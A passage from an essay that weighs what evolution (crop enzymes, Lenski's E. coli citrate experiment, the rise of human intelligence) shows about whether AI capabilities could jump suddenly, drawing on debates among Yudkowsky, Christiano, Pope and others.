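At three bits a generation, selection would add 24,000 bits to the genome in 200,000 years, about as much information as a page of text. Children don't inherit what their parents learned, so each of them has to start again. But a company that has trained one capable model can run a thousand copies of it as soon as it has enough machines.

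Kaura also points to a limit on how tightly neurons can pack into a skull. Smaller neurons sit closer together and so communicate faster, but human neurons would start to fire at random if they were much smaller. Chips have a similar limit, but there is no reason it should fall at the same level of intelligence.

Of the biological constraints on intelligence, energy is the one that computers escape least. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, describes the energy demand of large neural networks as increasingly prohibitive, and considers it an open question how closely hardware must resemble a brain to match its efficiency. Akarca, in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, asks whether AI designers should copy the way nervous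 systems economise on material, space and time.

The LessWrong discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI doom* centers on this point. One side argues that brains use their circuits so efficiently that a superintelligence on equivalent hardware couldn't think much faster. A critic replies that builders aren't limited to equivalent hardware, because they can add more material and power. Both can be right. Efficiency determines how much thinking a system can do with a given amount of electricity, so it affects how soon a powerful system is affordable and how many copies can run. But it doesn't limit the total to what one person can do with the energy from food.

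In *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017), Erik Hoel argues that the trade-offs come from the nature of intelligence and will therefore apply to machines too. Hoel appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a program might predict the next digit in a string of ones and zeros. For every string that continues as the program predicts, there is another that doesn't, so any such program is right half the time over all possible strings.

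But we never face all possible strings in equal numbers. The world is full of regularities, and a program that exploits them can do better on nearly every problem anybody cares about, though it would do worse in hypothetical universes without those regularities. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay points out that humans outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel says the case rests on a broader principle rather than on the theorems. Hoel has since added that single AI systems now do well across many tasks and that human-level general AI will probably arrive within Hoel's lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

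Foresight Institute's *The black box fallacy* points out that intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and primates, but superintelligence never evolved. The article suggests that two small brains are often more useful than one big brain that needs the same total resources, and that artificial brains will face the same choice. It tentatively concludes that machines won't go far above the human level. Machines do face that choice, but the tradeoff is very different. Each big brain in nature has to grow and learn from nothing, whereas a company trains a large model once and spreads the cost over every copy.

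Machines also face trade-offs that come from the task itself, like the berry picker's. A program searching for a proof, for example, has to decide when to abandon one approach and try another. But it can use a different level of persistence for each problem, while people are largely stuck with the level they have.

Bostrom and Sandberg's condition about other routes also applies to AI. Selection could never have made a silicon chip, which fully explains why evolution hasn't produced the gains that come from the chip, such as speed and easy copying. But if a forecaster expects a jump from a better learning rule, one that a network of neurons could follow just as well, we should still ask why brains don't use it. There may be a fitness valley in the way. Or brains may already use it, in which case AI researchers have yet to find it, and the company that does could gain a great deal at once.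 Algernon's law, which casts doubt on easy improvements to the human brain, is no reason to doubt that there are easy improvements to a machine that still lacks something the brain has.

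## Where has reasoning from evolution held, and where has it failed?

If Algernon's law is right about the human brain, pills that people take to sharpen a healthy mind should either do little or have drawbacks. Researchers have tested several of them, and the results mostly fit this prediction.

Creatine is a compound that cells use as a quick store of energy. The body makes some, meat supplies more, and athletes take it as a powder. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 randomised trials with 492 adults, some healthy and some ill. According to the summary in *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, memory improved by 0.31 standard deviations, which puts the average creatine taker ahead of about 62 per cent of people who didn't take it. People also got faster, by 0.31 standard deviations on attention tasks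 and 0.51 on tests of processing speed. But creatine had no significant effect on overall cognition or on executive function, which covers skills such as planning and self-control. The benefits were clearest in people with a health condition, and the evidence was of moderate quality for memory and lower quality for everything else.

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, raises levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, which carry signals between neurons. The figures for healthy people are older and harder to interpret. *Pills or Push-Ups?* quotes an effect of 1.4 standard deviations from a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues, which would put the average taker ahead of about 92 per cent of people on a placebo. If everyday memory improved that much, students would notice it themselves. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports that Repantis and colleagues found some effect on memory,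 but no significant improvement in attention or executive function. *The impact of neuroscience on society* finds the benefit for learning mainly in tests of delayed recall, and *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* notes that improvements often appear only on particular tasks, at particular doses and in some people.

*Pills or Push-Ups?* also covers caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and concludes that none of these drugs works better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

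This is roughly what Algernon's law predicts for drugs that mostly adjust systems the body already has. But it is a weaker test than it looks. Doctors usually prescribe methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the modest results of a few drugs developed for patients are little evidence about drugs that nobody has yet designed for healthy people.

Mice allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can change one gene and leave the rest alone. NR2B is part of the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps neurons strengthen their connections when signals arrive together. Mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain learn and remember better. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reports the same kind of memory gain in rats.

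These mice had better memory but also felt more pain of one kind. According to *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, they reacted normally in tests of brief pain but more strongly after inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that they were still unusually sensitive to touch three days after being injected with one of the two irritants tested.

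Natural selection could probably have produced this change easily. The behaviour of NMDA receptors normally shifts as a mouse grows up, and the extra NR2B reversed that shift. A mutation that only weakened the shift might have achieved much of what the engineers did. So there was good reason to expect a drawback, and *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* suggests that the extra pain helps explain why learning doesn't raise NR2B levels.

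That explanation is plausible but unproven. Pain would account for the missing mutation only if mice that hurt more after an injury left fewer descendants in the wild, and these experiments measured only pain. The mutation's real disadvantage could be something else that nobody has looked for. And a person with access to painkillers might reasonably accept more pain in exchange for the mutation's benefits, even if that trade was bad for mice.

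### Has evolution already found the best Rubisco?

Plants use the enzyme rubisco to capture carbon dioxide and build it into sugar. Rubisco works slowly, and it also reacts with oxygen, which wastes energy and carbon. In most crops at 25°C, about a quarter of its reactions use oxygen, and *Synthetic biology in plants* puts the resulting loss of yield at about 30 per cent or more. Nearly every photosynthetic organism depends on rubisco, and it has been under natural selection for over two billion years. The evolutionary argument is that if a much better version were possible, some plant would already have it.

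The usual answer is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Rubisco first prepares a sugar molecule to react, and then either gas can attack it. Changes that make the enzyme better at favouring carbon dioxide tend to slow the reaction. Biochemists measure accuracy by a number called specificity, S:

(reactions with CO₂) / (reactions with O₂) = S × [CO₂] / [O₂]

The square brackets stand for the concentrations of the gases around the enzyme. If a quarter of the reactions use oxygen, the ratio on the left is 3 to 1. Doubling the specificity would raise it to 6 to 1 and cut oxygen's share to about 14 per cent. Under a strict trade-off, it would also make the enzyme slower.

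Much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from comparing species, but related species are not independent attempts. A survey of height and hair colour that happened to include a tall, red-haired family of a hundred would seem to show that red hair makes people tall. Green plants inherited their Rubisco from common ancestors, so a few ancient accidents can likewise look like a law of chemistry.

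Rubisco's trade-offs shrink when researchers account for shared ancestry. The strongest trade-off reported in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* is between the enzyme's speed and how readily it takes up carbon dioxide, and variation in one explains only 21 to 37 per cent of the variation in the other. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants* reports that the Rubiscos of red algae and their relatives tend to have high specificity and lose less speed for it. But the same review describes an analysis that still found Rubisco's evolution constrained by the enzyme's mechanism, with very little variation between versions.

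Biochemists have argued over this. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018), in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*, proposed that Rubisco may be less constrained than most of their colleagues thought. In a commentary on that paper, Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) stressed that the enzyme's chemical mechanism is still poorly understood. The *Response* to them pointed to far more variation among Rubiscos than anyone had expected.

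A much better Rubisco is impossible if chemistry sets the limit, but if the limit is mostly ancestry, one may be possible that evolution simply hasn't reached.

Engineers have had mixed results. *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes tobacco plants in which researchers had replaced the native Rubisco with one from a bacterium. The bacterial enzyme was about twice as fast, but its affinity for carbon dioxide was about eight times lower, which looks very much like a trade-off. The plants could live only in air with 1 per cent carbon dioxide, roughly 25 times the normal level.

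Another group made two small changes to a different bacterial Rubisco and improved both its speed, by 60 per cent, and its specificity, by 7 per cent. Tobacco plants with the altered enzyme grew up to twice as well as plants with the unaltered bacterial version. That comparison was not with ordinary tobacco, so it shows only that a poor Rubisco can improve in both respects at once, which is less surprising than improving a good one. According to Huang and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated a catalytic improvement in plant Rubisco as of November 2026. The sceptic's forecast about this enzyme has held so far, though the usual reason for it may be wrong.

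### A shortcut that plants didn't have

Plant scientists have made more progress by leaving Rubisco alone and changing what happens after it reacts with oxygen. That reaction leads to a toxic by-product called glycolate. Plants recycle glycolate through photorespiration, a process that spans several compartments of the cell, uses energy and releases carbon dioxide the plant had already captured.

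In *Synthetic glycolate metabolism pathways stimulate crop growth and productivity in the field*, South, Cavanagh and colleagues (2019) gave tobacco plants a shorter pathway for breaking down glycolate. They tried three designs in 17 versions, all of which break it down inside the chloroplast, where Rubisco works. The best design combined a gene from a green alga with one from a pumpkin. In some plants, the team also suppressed the transporter that normally carries glycolate out of the chloroplast, so that more of it would go through the new pathway.

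Over two field seasons, plants with the best design and the suppressed transporter produced 20 and then 24 per cent more dry mass than ordinary tobacco. South and colleagues say crop productivity normally improves by less than 2 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, a gain of 24 per cent is about 11 years of progress, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity if farmers received it all at once. Farmers haven't yet received that gain, and tobacco leaves are a poor guide to grain harvests.

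Meacham-Hensold, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcutting photorespiration*, review what happened when researchers moved the same design into food crops:

| Field trial | Shortcut only | Shortcut with transporter suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 2017 (plant mass) | 10% gain, not statistically significant | 24% gain |
| Potato, season with heatwaves (tuber mass) | 30% gain | 14% gain |
| Potato, milder season (tuber mass) | 9.5% gain | Worse than ordinary potatoes |
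| Rice (grain) | Up to 35% gain | No gain in moderate temperatures |

The extra step that helped tobacco did not help the other crops. Most of these trials used small plots at a single site, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the larger gain in a hot season makes sense, because Rubisco reacts with oxygen more often as the temperature rises. *Photosynthetic Responses to Rising CO2 and Temperature*, a 2026 review, also finds signs that these shortcuts help most in the heat.

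Tobacco lacked the algal gene because it can't cross with an alga, but that doesn't fully explain why it never evolved a shortcut. Another group built a shortcut for rice entirely from plant genes, and it raised the grain yield too. A plant already has most of the enzymes it would need, but they work in other compartments.

A better explanation is a fitness valley. Huang and colleagues report that when engineers move only the first enzyme, glycolate oxidase, into the chloroplast, it produces hydrogen peroxide there and damages the plant. When they added two more enzymes, one of which removes the peroxide, the plants grew larger than normal. Selection would have had to favour the harmful first step before the other two could make it worthwhile. Suppressing the transporter has the same problem, since South and colleagues found that it harmed plants without the shortcut.

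Selection did reduce photorespiration in some other plants. Maize and sugar cane are C₄ plants, which concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco and so suppress its reaction with oxygen. Plants have evolved this system many times. Anyone who looked only at tobacco or rice and concluded that no large improvement was available would have overlooked plants that already had one.

Some of the gains also differ from what selection favours. Two early shortcuts made rice photosynthesise more but set fewer seeds. *Climate change challenges, plant science solutions* reports that one of them raised photosynthesis by 22 per cent, but its yield gains varied with the season. Lin, Long and colleagues (2025) therefore put that shortcut into potatoes, which farmers grow from tubers and which need no pollination (*Synthetic photorespiratory bypass more stably increases potato yield per plant*). Yield per plant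 rose in trials across China. A wild plant that grew more leaf and fewer seeds would usually lose out, so "evolution would have found it" was partly right about those two designs, but it did not rule out a gain for potato farmers, who harvest tubers rather than seeds.

### Enzymes that join carbon to silicon

Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and many organisms use silica to build shells or stiffen their stems. Yet no known organism makes carbon-silicon bonds. Their absence after billions of years of evolution might seem to show that biology can't make them.

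In 2016 Frances Arnold's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology made an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, a bond that no known natural enzyme makes. The researchers started with a protein that a heat-loving bacterium uses to carry electrons. They improved it by directed evolution, which means making many variants, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. *Machine learning-guided co-optimization of fitness and diversity facilitates combinatorial library design* notes that the final enzyme had three changes and took three rounds. Similar work produced a version that joins carbon to boron, which no known natural enzyme does either.

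In each round, the researchers tried the possible amino acids at one position in the protein. Each position has 19 alternatives, so three positions offer only 57 replacements, far fewer than the number of mutants a flask of bacteria produces in a day. Natural selection also works one change at a time, so neither the number of attempts nor the kind of step can explain why it never happened in nature.

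Nature lacked both a use for the enzyme and the ingredients for its reaction. Chemists supply the silicon compound it works on, which contains a bond between silicon and hydrogen. *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* calls these "contrived conditions" and points out that such bonds break down within hours in a mammal's body. A wild bacterium with the right three mutations would have had nothing to use them on, so billions of years of evolution were not really a search for this enzyme.

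This is an easy case, because anyone who asked whether selection had ever favoured the bond would have given little weight to its absence. It refutes only the loosest version of the argument, that evolution has already tried everything.

### One flask out of twelve

The hardest case for a forecaster is an experiment in which the search was real, long and closely watched. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. They live in flasks of broth containing a little glucose, and every day researchers move a sample from each flask into fresh broth. The researchers also freeze samples along the way and can revive them years later.

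The broth contains a second possible food, citrate, the substance that makes lemons sour. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace it to a recipe from 1950, when extra citrate improved a laboratory method that used penicillin. Later laboratories kept the citrate when they adopted the recipe. The broth has 1,700 micromoles of citrate per litre and 139 of glucose. Both molecules contain six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose.

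*E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help define the species. The bacterium has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present.

After 33,127 generations, one of the flasks turned cloudy. National Geographic's *a new step in evolution* (2008) explains that this sometimes happens when other bacteria contaminate a flask and eat the citrate. This time the bacteria were Lenski's own. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the change to a copying error. By generation 31,500, the error had duplicated 2,933 DNA letters, which put a second copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The first bacteria with this mutation could hardly use citrate. Their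 descendants gained more copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in one case, and another mutation later helped them absorb all the citrate in a day. The population grew to several times its former size.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested two explanations for why the innovation took so long to evolve. The mutation might have been very rare but equally likely at any time, or the population might have needed other mutations first. To find out which, Blount revived frozen bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again.

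None of 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor learned to use citrate. By the formula used for the hundred laboratories, the chance that n cells all fail drops to 5 per cent when each cell's chance of success is about 3/n. So a failure in 8.4 trillion cells makes any rate above

3 / (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹³

unlikely, and this matches the upper limit that Blount and colleagues give. Another nine trillion cells, from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations, also produced nothing.

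Bacteria from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. In replays that started from 270 frozen samples, 13 produced citrate users, all from generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into three long-lived branches. In the branch that eventually used citrate, 8 of 37 samples succeeded, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve. Those mutations have no known effect that a researcher could screen for, so someone examining the bacteria at generation 25,000 would have seen nothing unusual.

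Leon and colleagues complicated this account by building the citrate mutation into older strains. In the original ancestor, the mutation gave an advantage of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference they could measure. Blount's screens may have missed such weak growth. But early in the experiment, other mutations gave bacteria larger gains on glucose, and those bacteria would have outcompeted a citrate user with a 1 per cent advantage. In 11 of 23 later strains the mutation was harmful, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 per cent. A weak citrate user could last long enough to improve only after more mutations had removed the harm and adaptation to glucose had slowed. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified an earlier mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate and happened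 to help the first citrate users too.

### What should an observer have forecast at generation 30,000?

At generation 30,000, the failure of *E. coli* to evolve a way to use citrate was weaker evidence against future success than it seemed. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) covers the paper that announced the eventual success, in which Blount, Borland and Lenski noted that each population had tested billions of mutations without finding a way to use citrate. But the mutants in a flask all shared the same genetic background. If that background made the citrate mutation useless or harmful, a billion more mutants would fail for the same reason.

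It makes more sense to count populations over time. Twelve populations for 30,000 generations make 360,000 population-generations without a success. If the observer assumes a constant rate of success, and considers every possible rate equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one success in the next t population-generations is t / (T + t), where T is the length of the failure so far. For the next 3,000 generations in all twelve flasks, that gives

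36,000 / (360,000 + 36,000) ≈ 9 per cent.

For any particular flask, it is less than 1 per cent.

A forecast of 9 per cent would have been reasonable even though the event then happened, since events with that probability happen about one time in eleven. Later evidence suggests that the estimate was, if anything, a little high. After 30 years and more than 60,000 generations, Leon and colleagues reported that still only one of the twelve populations used citrate. One success in over 720,000 population-generations implies a chance of about 5 per cent over the period the observer was forecasting.

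The observer could also have known how much there was to gain, because the recipe for the broth showed that the bacteria were leaving most of the carbon unused. A sensible forecast would therefore have given a low probability of a very large effect. Replaying evolution from old and recent frozen samples would have shown that recent bacteria were more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate, and that one branch of one population was the most likely source. This would have taken months of work and trillions of cells, and nobody had much reason to do it before the flask turned cloudy.

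The experiment also supports the claim that inventions have precursors, but it shows that a precursor may give little warning. Weak citrate users existed about 1,500 generations before they took over. At roughly 2,200 generations a year, that is about eight months, after more than fourteen years with no citrate users. They were extremely rare for most of those months, so anyone measuring only the total number of bacteria would have seen a jump.

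### The pattern, and who picked the cases

Reasoning from evolution has done best where an ordinary mutation could have made the same change, such as producing more of a receptor that mice already have. It has failed where the improvement needed several changes before the first one became useful, or needed ingredients that the organism never encountered. Rubisco remains in dispute because nobody knows which of these cases it belongs to.

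A large unused resource may be a better reason to expect a jump than an inefficient process, though this is only a suggestion from a few cases. The tobacco shortcut made an existing process less wasteful, and the gain was 24 per cent. The citrate mutation gave the bacteria a food supply twelve times as large as the one they had been using, and the population multiplied.

These cases are a biased sample. Biologists tell the citrate story because it is surprising, and few people write about the eleven flasks in which the bacteria never evolved to use citrate. Huang and colleagues warn that unsuccessful designs for photorespiration may never be published. One of the three designs that South and colleagues did publish had little effect on growth, and about a quarter of the plant lines with it were stunted and had yellow leaves. For every celebrated improvement that evolution missed, there may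 be many unrecorded proposals that the sceptic was right to doubt.

Hindsight is also a problem. Once we know that a laboratory has made an enzyme that forms carbon–silicon bonds, it is easy to explain why evolution never did. If every attempt had failed, we could have explained evolution's failure just as convincingly by pointing to the chemistry of silicon. A fair test would judge the search conditions before the result is known.

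Poplar trees offered one such opportunity. The company Living Carbon put a version of the tobacco shortcut into poplars and reported up to 53 per cent more mass after five months in a controlled environment. Meacham-Hensold and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that field trials were under way. A sceptic could have predicted a much smaller gain outdoors because wild trees have competed for light and carbon for millions of years, though an optimist could have replied that no poplar had ever had the algal gene.

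## What does the rapid rise of human intelligence show about AI?

Everything that separates humans from chimpanzees evolved in roughly the last 1 per cent of the history of brains. When their last common ancestor lived, about six million years ago, animals had had nervous systems for more than half a billion years, and none had invented anything more elaborate than a simple tool. An observer at that time could have used the sceptic's argument to wrongly dismiss the possibility of human intelligence, reasoning that if a modest change to the brain could produce a species able to fly to the Moon, it would have happened already.

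Yudkowsky thinks that if a fairly small change turned something like a chimpanzee into a human, engineers might also find a small change, missed for years, that greatly increases an AI's general ability.

### How small was the change?

The obvious difference is that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a human's cerebral cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened out, while a chimpanzee's would cover only one.

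But Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, doubts that size explains most of the gap. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, had needed only a larger brain, *Homo sapiens* would probably have taken much less time to evolve. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works.

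Neuron counts suggest that a larger brain was more useful to our ancestors than to most animals. Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed these counts in 2021, using work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, but in primates the power is about 1.1. Tripling the neurons therefore makes a rodent's brain 5.8 times as heavy and a primate's only 3.3 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex as a capybara's 76-gram brain.

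Humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as chimpanzees and close to what a scaled-up primate brain should have. An elephant has more neurons than we do, but 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. Our cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's. So part of the preparation for human intelligence was a compact brain design that monkeys already had. Like the early mutations in Lenski's bacteria, this design would have given an observer little reason to expect what followed.

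Yudkowsky also argues that improvement didn't get harder as human intelligence evolved. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from there to us. Brains also kept growing, although they use a lot of energy. If extra intelligence had stopped being worth the energy, our ancestors could have managed with smaller brains as brains became more efficient, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on lighting when bulbs improve. Instead, they used more energy for thinking, though better food might explain part of that increase.

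However, a quick change isn't necessarily a small one. Once our ancestors were competing mainly by their wits, selection may have worked on brains much harder than before. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that some mutations are useful only after others have spread. By his formula, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage spreads through a population of half a million in

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations.

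Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years, enough time for about 270 such mutations to spread one after another, or many more if they spread at the same time. The total change is small compared with evolving a brain from nothing, but it could still consist of hundreds or thousands of separate improvements. A research field that had to find that many would probably make gradual progress.

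### Was natural selection looking for it?

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are not very useful because evolution never selected them for usefulness. A chimpanzee's success in leaving offspring hardly depended on technology, science or teaching. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at all three, but selection would have done little to favour those changes. In terms of the search conditions, selection was not a search for these abilities.

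If a breeder selects horses for speed for fifty years and then starts selecting them for pulling a plough, pulling will probably improve quickly at first because nobody has yet taken the easy gains. Christiano thinks something similar happened when cultural skills began to matter to our ancestors. AI companies, by contrast, have wanted useful systems all along, so he expects them to take such gains as they appear. Competition between companies is also part of his wider case for gradual progress.

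Shulman adds that large-brained animals might have gained little from becoming cleverer, because a whale has no hands and a grazing animal doesn't need a clever plan to find grass. Shulman guesses that intelligence could have brought an elephant or an orca a tenth to a quarter of the reproductive benefit it brought people.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over this reply. Yudkowsky's main objection is that selection didn't favour scientific ability in humans either. It favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit their neighbours, and the same kind of brain turned out to be able to build a nuclear power plant. Selection adds genes slowly, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, comparatively few changes must be able to produce them all. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says it isn't obvious to him why evolution's indifference to science is an answer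 to the fact that humans got good at it so fast.

This is a good objection, because Christiano's reply explains why evolution took so long to find the change but not why the change helped with so many things that nobody's ancestors ever did. But Yudkowsky's point doesn't show that AI developers must find the whole package at once. He grants that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when people aim for it, and that language models such as GPT-3 had already become broad without being deep. AI has since developed partly in this way, and companies earned money from language models for years before the models could do much of a researcher's job.

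Christiano's argument also depends on AI developers being better than evolution at noticing simple improvements. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that they will continually pursue all the simple but powerful improvements. He suspects that biologists who had never seen an animal learn from a culture would not have predicted that doing so would help chimpanzees enormously.

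Ngo also worries that developers often can't train an AI directly for what they want. They may instead train it on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work. An ability that nobody was measuring could then improve abruptly, much as happened in our ancestors. But Ngo suggests that AI's usefulness may rise more smoothly because people can fill in for whatever an AI can't do, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

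Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, has summarised the disagreement underlying Shulman and Yudkowsky's discussion. According to Shah, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that there is one main source of power over the world, which might be called general cognition. They think chimpanzees lack it, and that once it appears it goes straight to the human level or beyond. Christiano, in Shah's summary, thinks there is only a growing collection of increasingly general methods, each with somewhat more impact than the last.

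Shulman, who leans towards Christiano's side, said that huge kinks in the graphs of AI's loss on programming or mathematics would be evidence for Yudkowsky's side if they were caused by a local discovery and not by larger inputs. The steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 could be such a kink, but not if gw is right that it came mostly from a backlog of research and postponed increases in scale.

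### Did culture make the difference?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the leap to humans passing on some of what they learned. (The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly race ahead of the process that trained it.) Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only genes.

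Pope illustrates how much learning was being lost. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. So brains could improve gradually for millions of years with little effect, and progress could then suddenly speed up when people began to keep what they learned. Like the bad solvent in the catalyst example, this loss of learning held back every animal, however good its brain was.

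The timing fits this fairly well. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) notes that the great leap came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, and Neanderthals, who never farmed, may have had larger brains than ours.

Culture can also take off suddenly even if the skills behind it improve gradually. Suppose each generation has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly from the one before. The skill then lasts ten generations on average, including the inventor's. At 95 per cent it lasts 20, and at 99 per cent it lasts 100. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that support this pattern, and thinks it may be one reason why other apes have so little culture. Ngo finds it slightly more likely that selection didn't favour cultural skills directly, since speaking is useless without a listener and listeners risk being deceived.

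Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. A company puts most of its compute into one large model, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them, and then making one small change to the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but recovering what went into the old ones wouldn't help much. If each model uses ten times the compute of the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the latest.

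Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of argument in 2013. He agrees that learning to share knowledge was a threshold, but doubts that humans have fully crossed it. People still spend twenty years learning what others already know, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another, like thousands of Einsteins who could read one another's minds. He adds that the printing press, a later improvement in sharing knowledge, seems to have brought larger gains than writing did. He also argues that culture can't be the whole explanation, because he thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains.

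He concedes that going from no shared knowledge to a little may have mattered more than going from a little to a lot. But farming and industry each brought another great acceleration long after people began accumulating knowledge, so it is hard to treat culture as a gain that could happen only once.

Pope is probably right that there is no 100,000-fold saving of this kind in AI training. There may still be a smaller one in how people use AI. When a model works out how to solve a problem during a conversation, its weights normally stay the same, so other copies don't learn the solution unless developers train on a record of the conversation. Developers have those records, so much less is lost than when a chimpanzee dies.

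Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AIs could speed up AI research or seek out data that teaches them new skills. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human intelligence, and thinks we should judge them on evidence from AI rather than from evolution.

### Is AI training like evolution at all?

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, disputes the comparison more directly in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Byrnes describes the usual version, in which a training process takes the place of evolution and designs an intelligent system that its makers don't understand. Byrnes thinks it is more natural to compare evolution with the engineers, the genome with the program they write, and what a person learns in one lifetime with training. People developed aeroplanes by studying birds and air, building things and fixing what went wrong, not by breeding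 generations of flying machines at random.

On this view, the millions of years that evolution took are weak evidence about how long AI will take. Evolution also had a chicken-and-egg problem that AI developers don't have: early humans gained little by sharing ideas if nobody was listening, and little by listening if nobody was sharing. An AI can start with everything people have written, so a long wait for culture is unlikely, but AI has also already had part of the benefit that culture brought to humans.

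Byrnes's comparison doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, though. If the genome is like a program, humans and chimpanzees differ in their code, and a fairly limited rewrite of that code produced a much better learner. Byrnes himself expects a new kind of learning algorithm to lead to human-level AI.

Soares's position is close to this. He expects some new AI systems to differ from older ones as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, differed from its predecessor AlphaGo. AlphaZero's designers rebuilt the system rather than just training AlphaGo a bit more, and the new version learned much faster. Soares thinks people misunderstand him when they say he expects one system to leap forward in the middle of its training.

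A jump could plausibly happen that way. But if other groups already have precursors of the new system, even a system that learns very quickly may end up only slightly better than the previous best.

### What if only the lucky planets have anyone to ask?

So far the argument has been about how suddenly human intelligence arose. People also use the fact that it arose at all as evidence that AI is achievable. Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, they argue, so engineers who know what they want should be able to produce it too.

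Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a problem with this. People on any planet where intelligence evolved will look back and find that evolution produced them, whether this happens on most planets with life or takes such extraordinary luck that it happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Interviewing only the survivors of a shipwreck has the same flaw, since they all reached the shore, whether most of the passengers did or almost none.

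How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is 10 or lower.

The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being many people. They give different odds of heads to tails:

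| Assumption | On waking | After learning the room is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| With self-indication added | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 |

Self-indication strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more people like us. Someone who began with even odds would end up 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against the extreme version of hard evolution. But it is strange to settle a question about biology so firmly without any biological evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many people like us, we should be certain that it does. Under self-sampling among intelligent beings, the mere fact that we evolved is not evidence either way, so we need other evidence.

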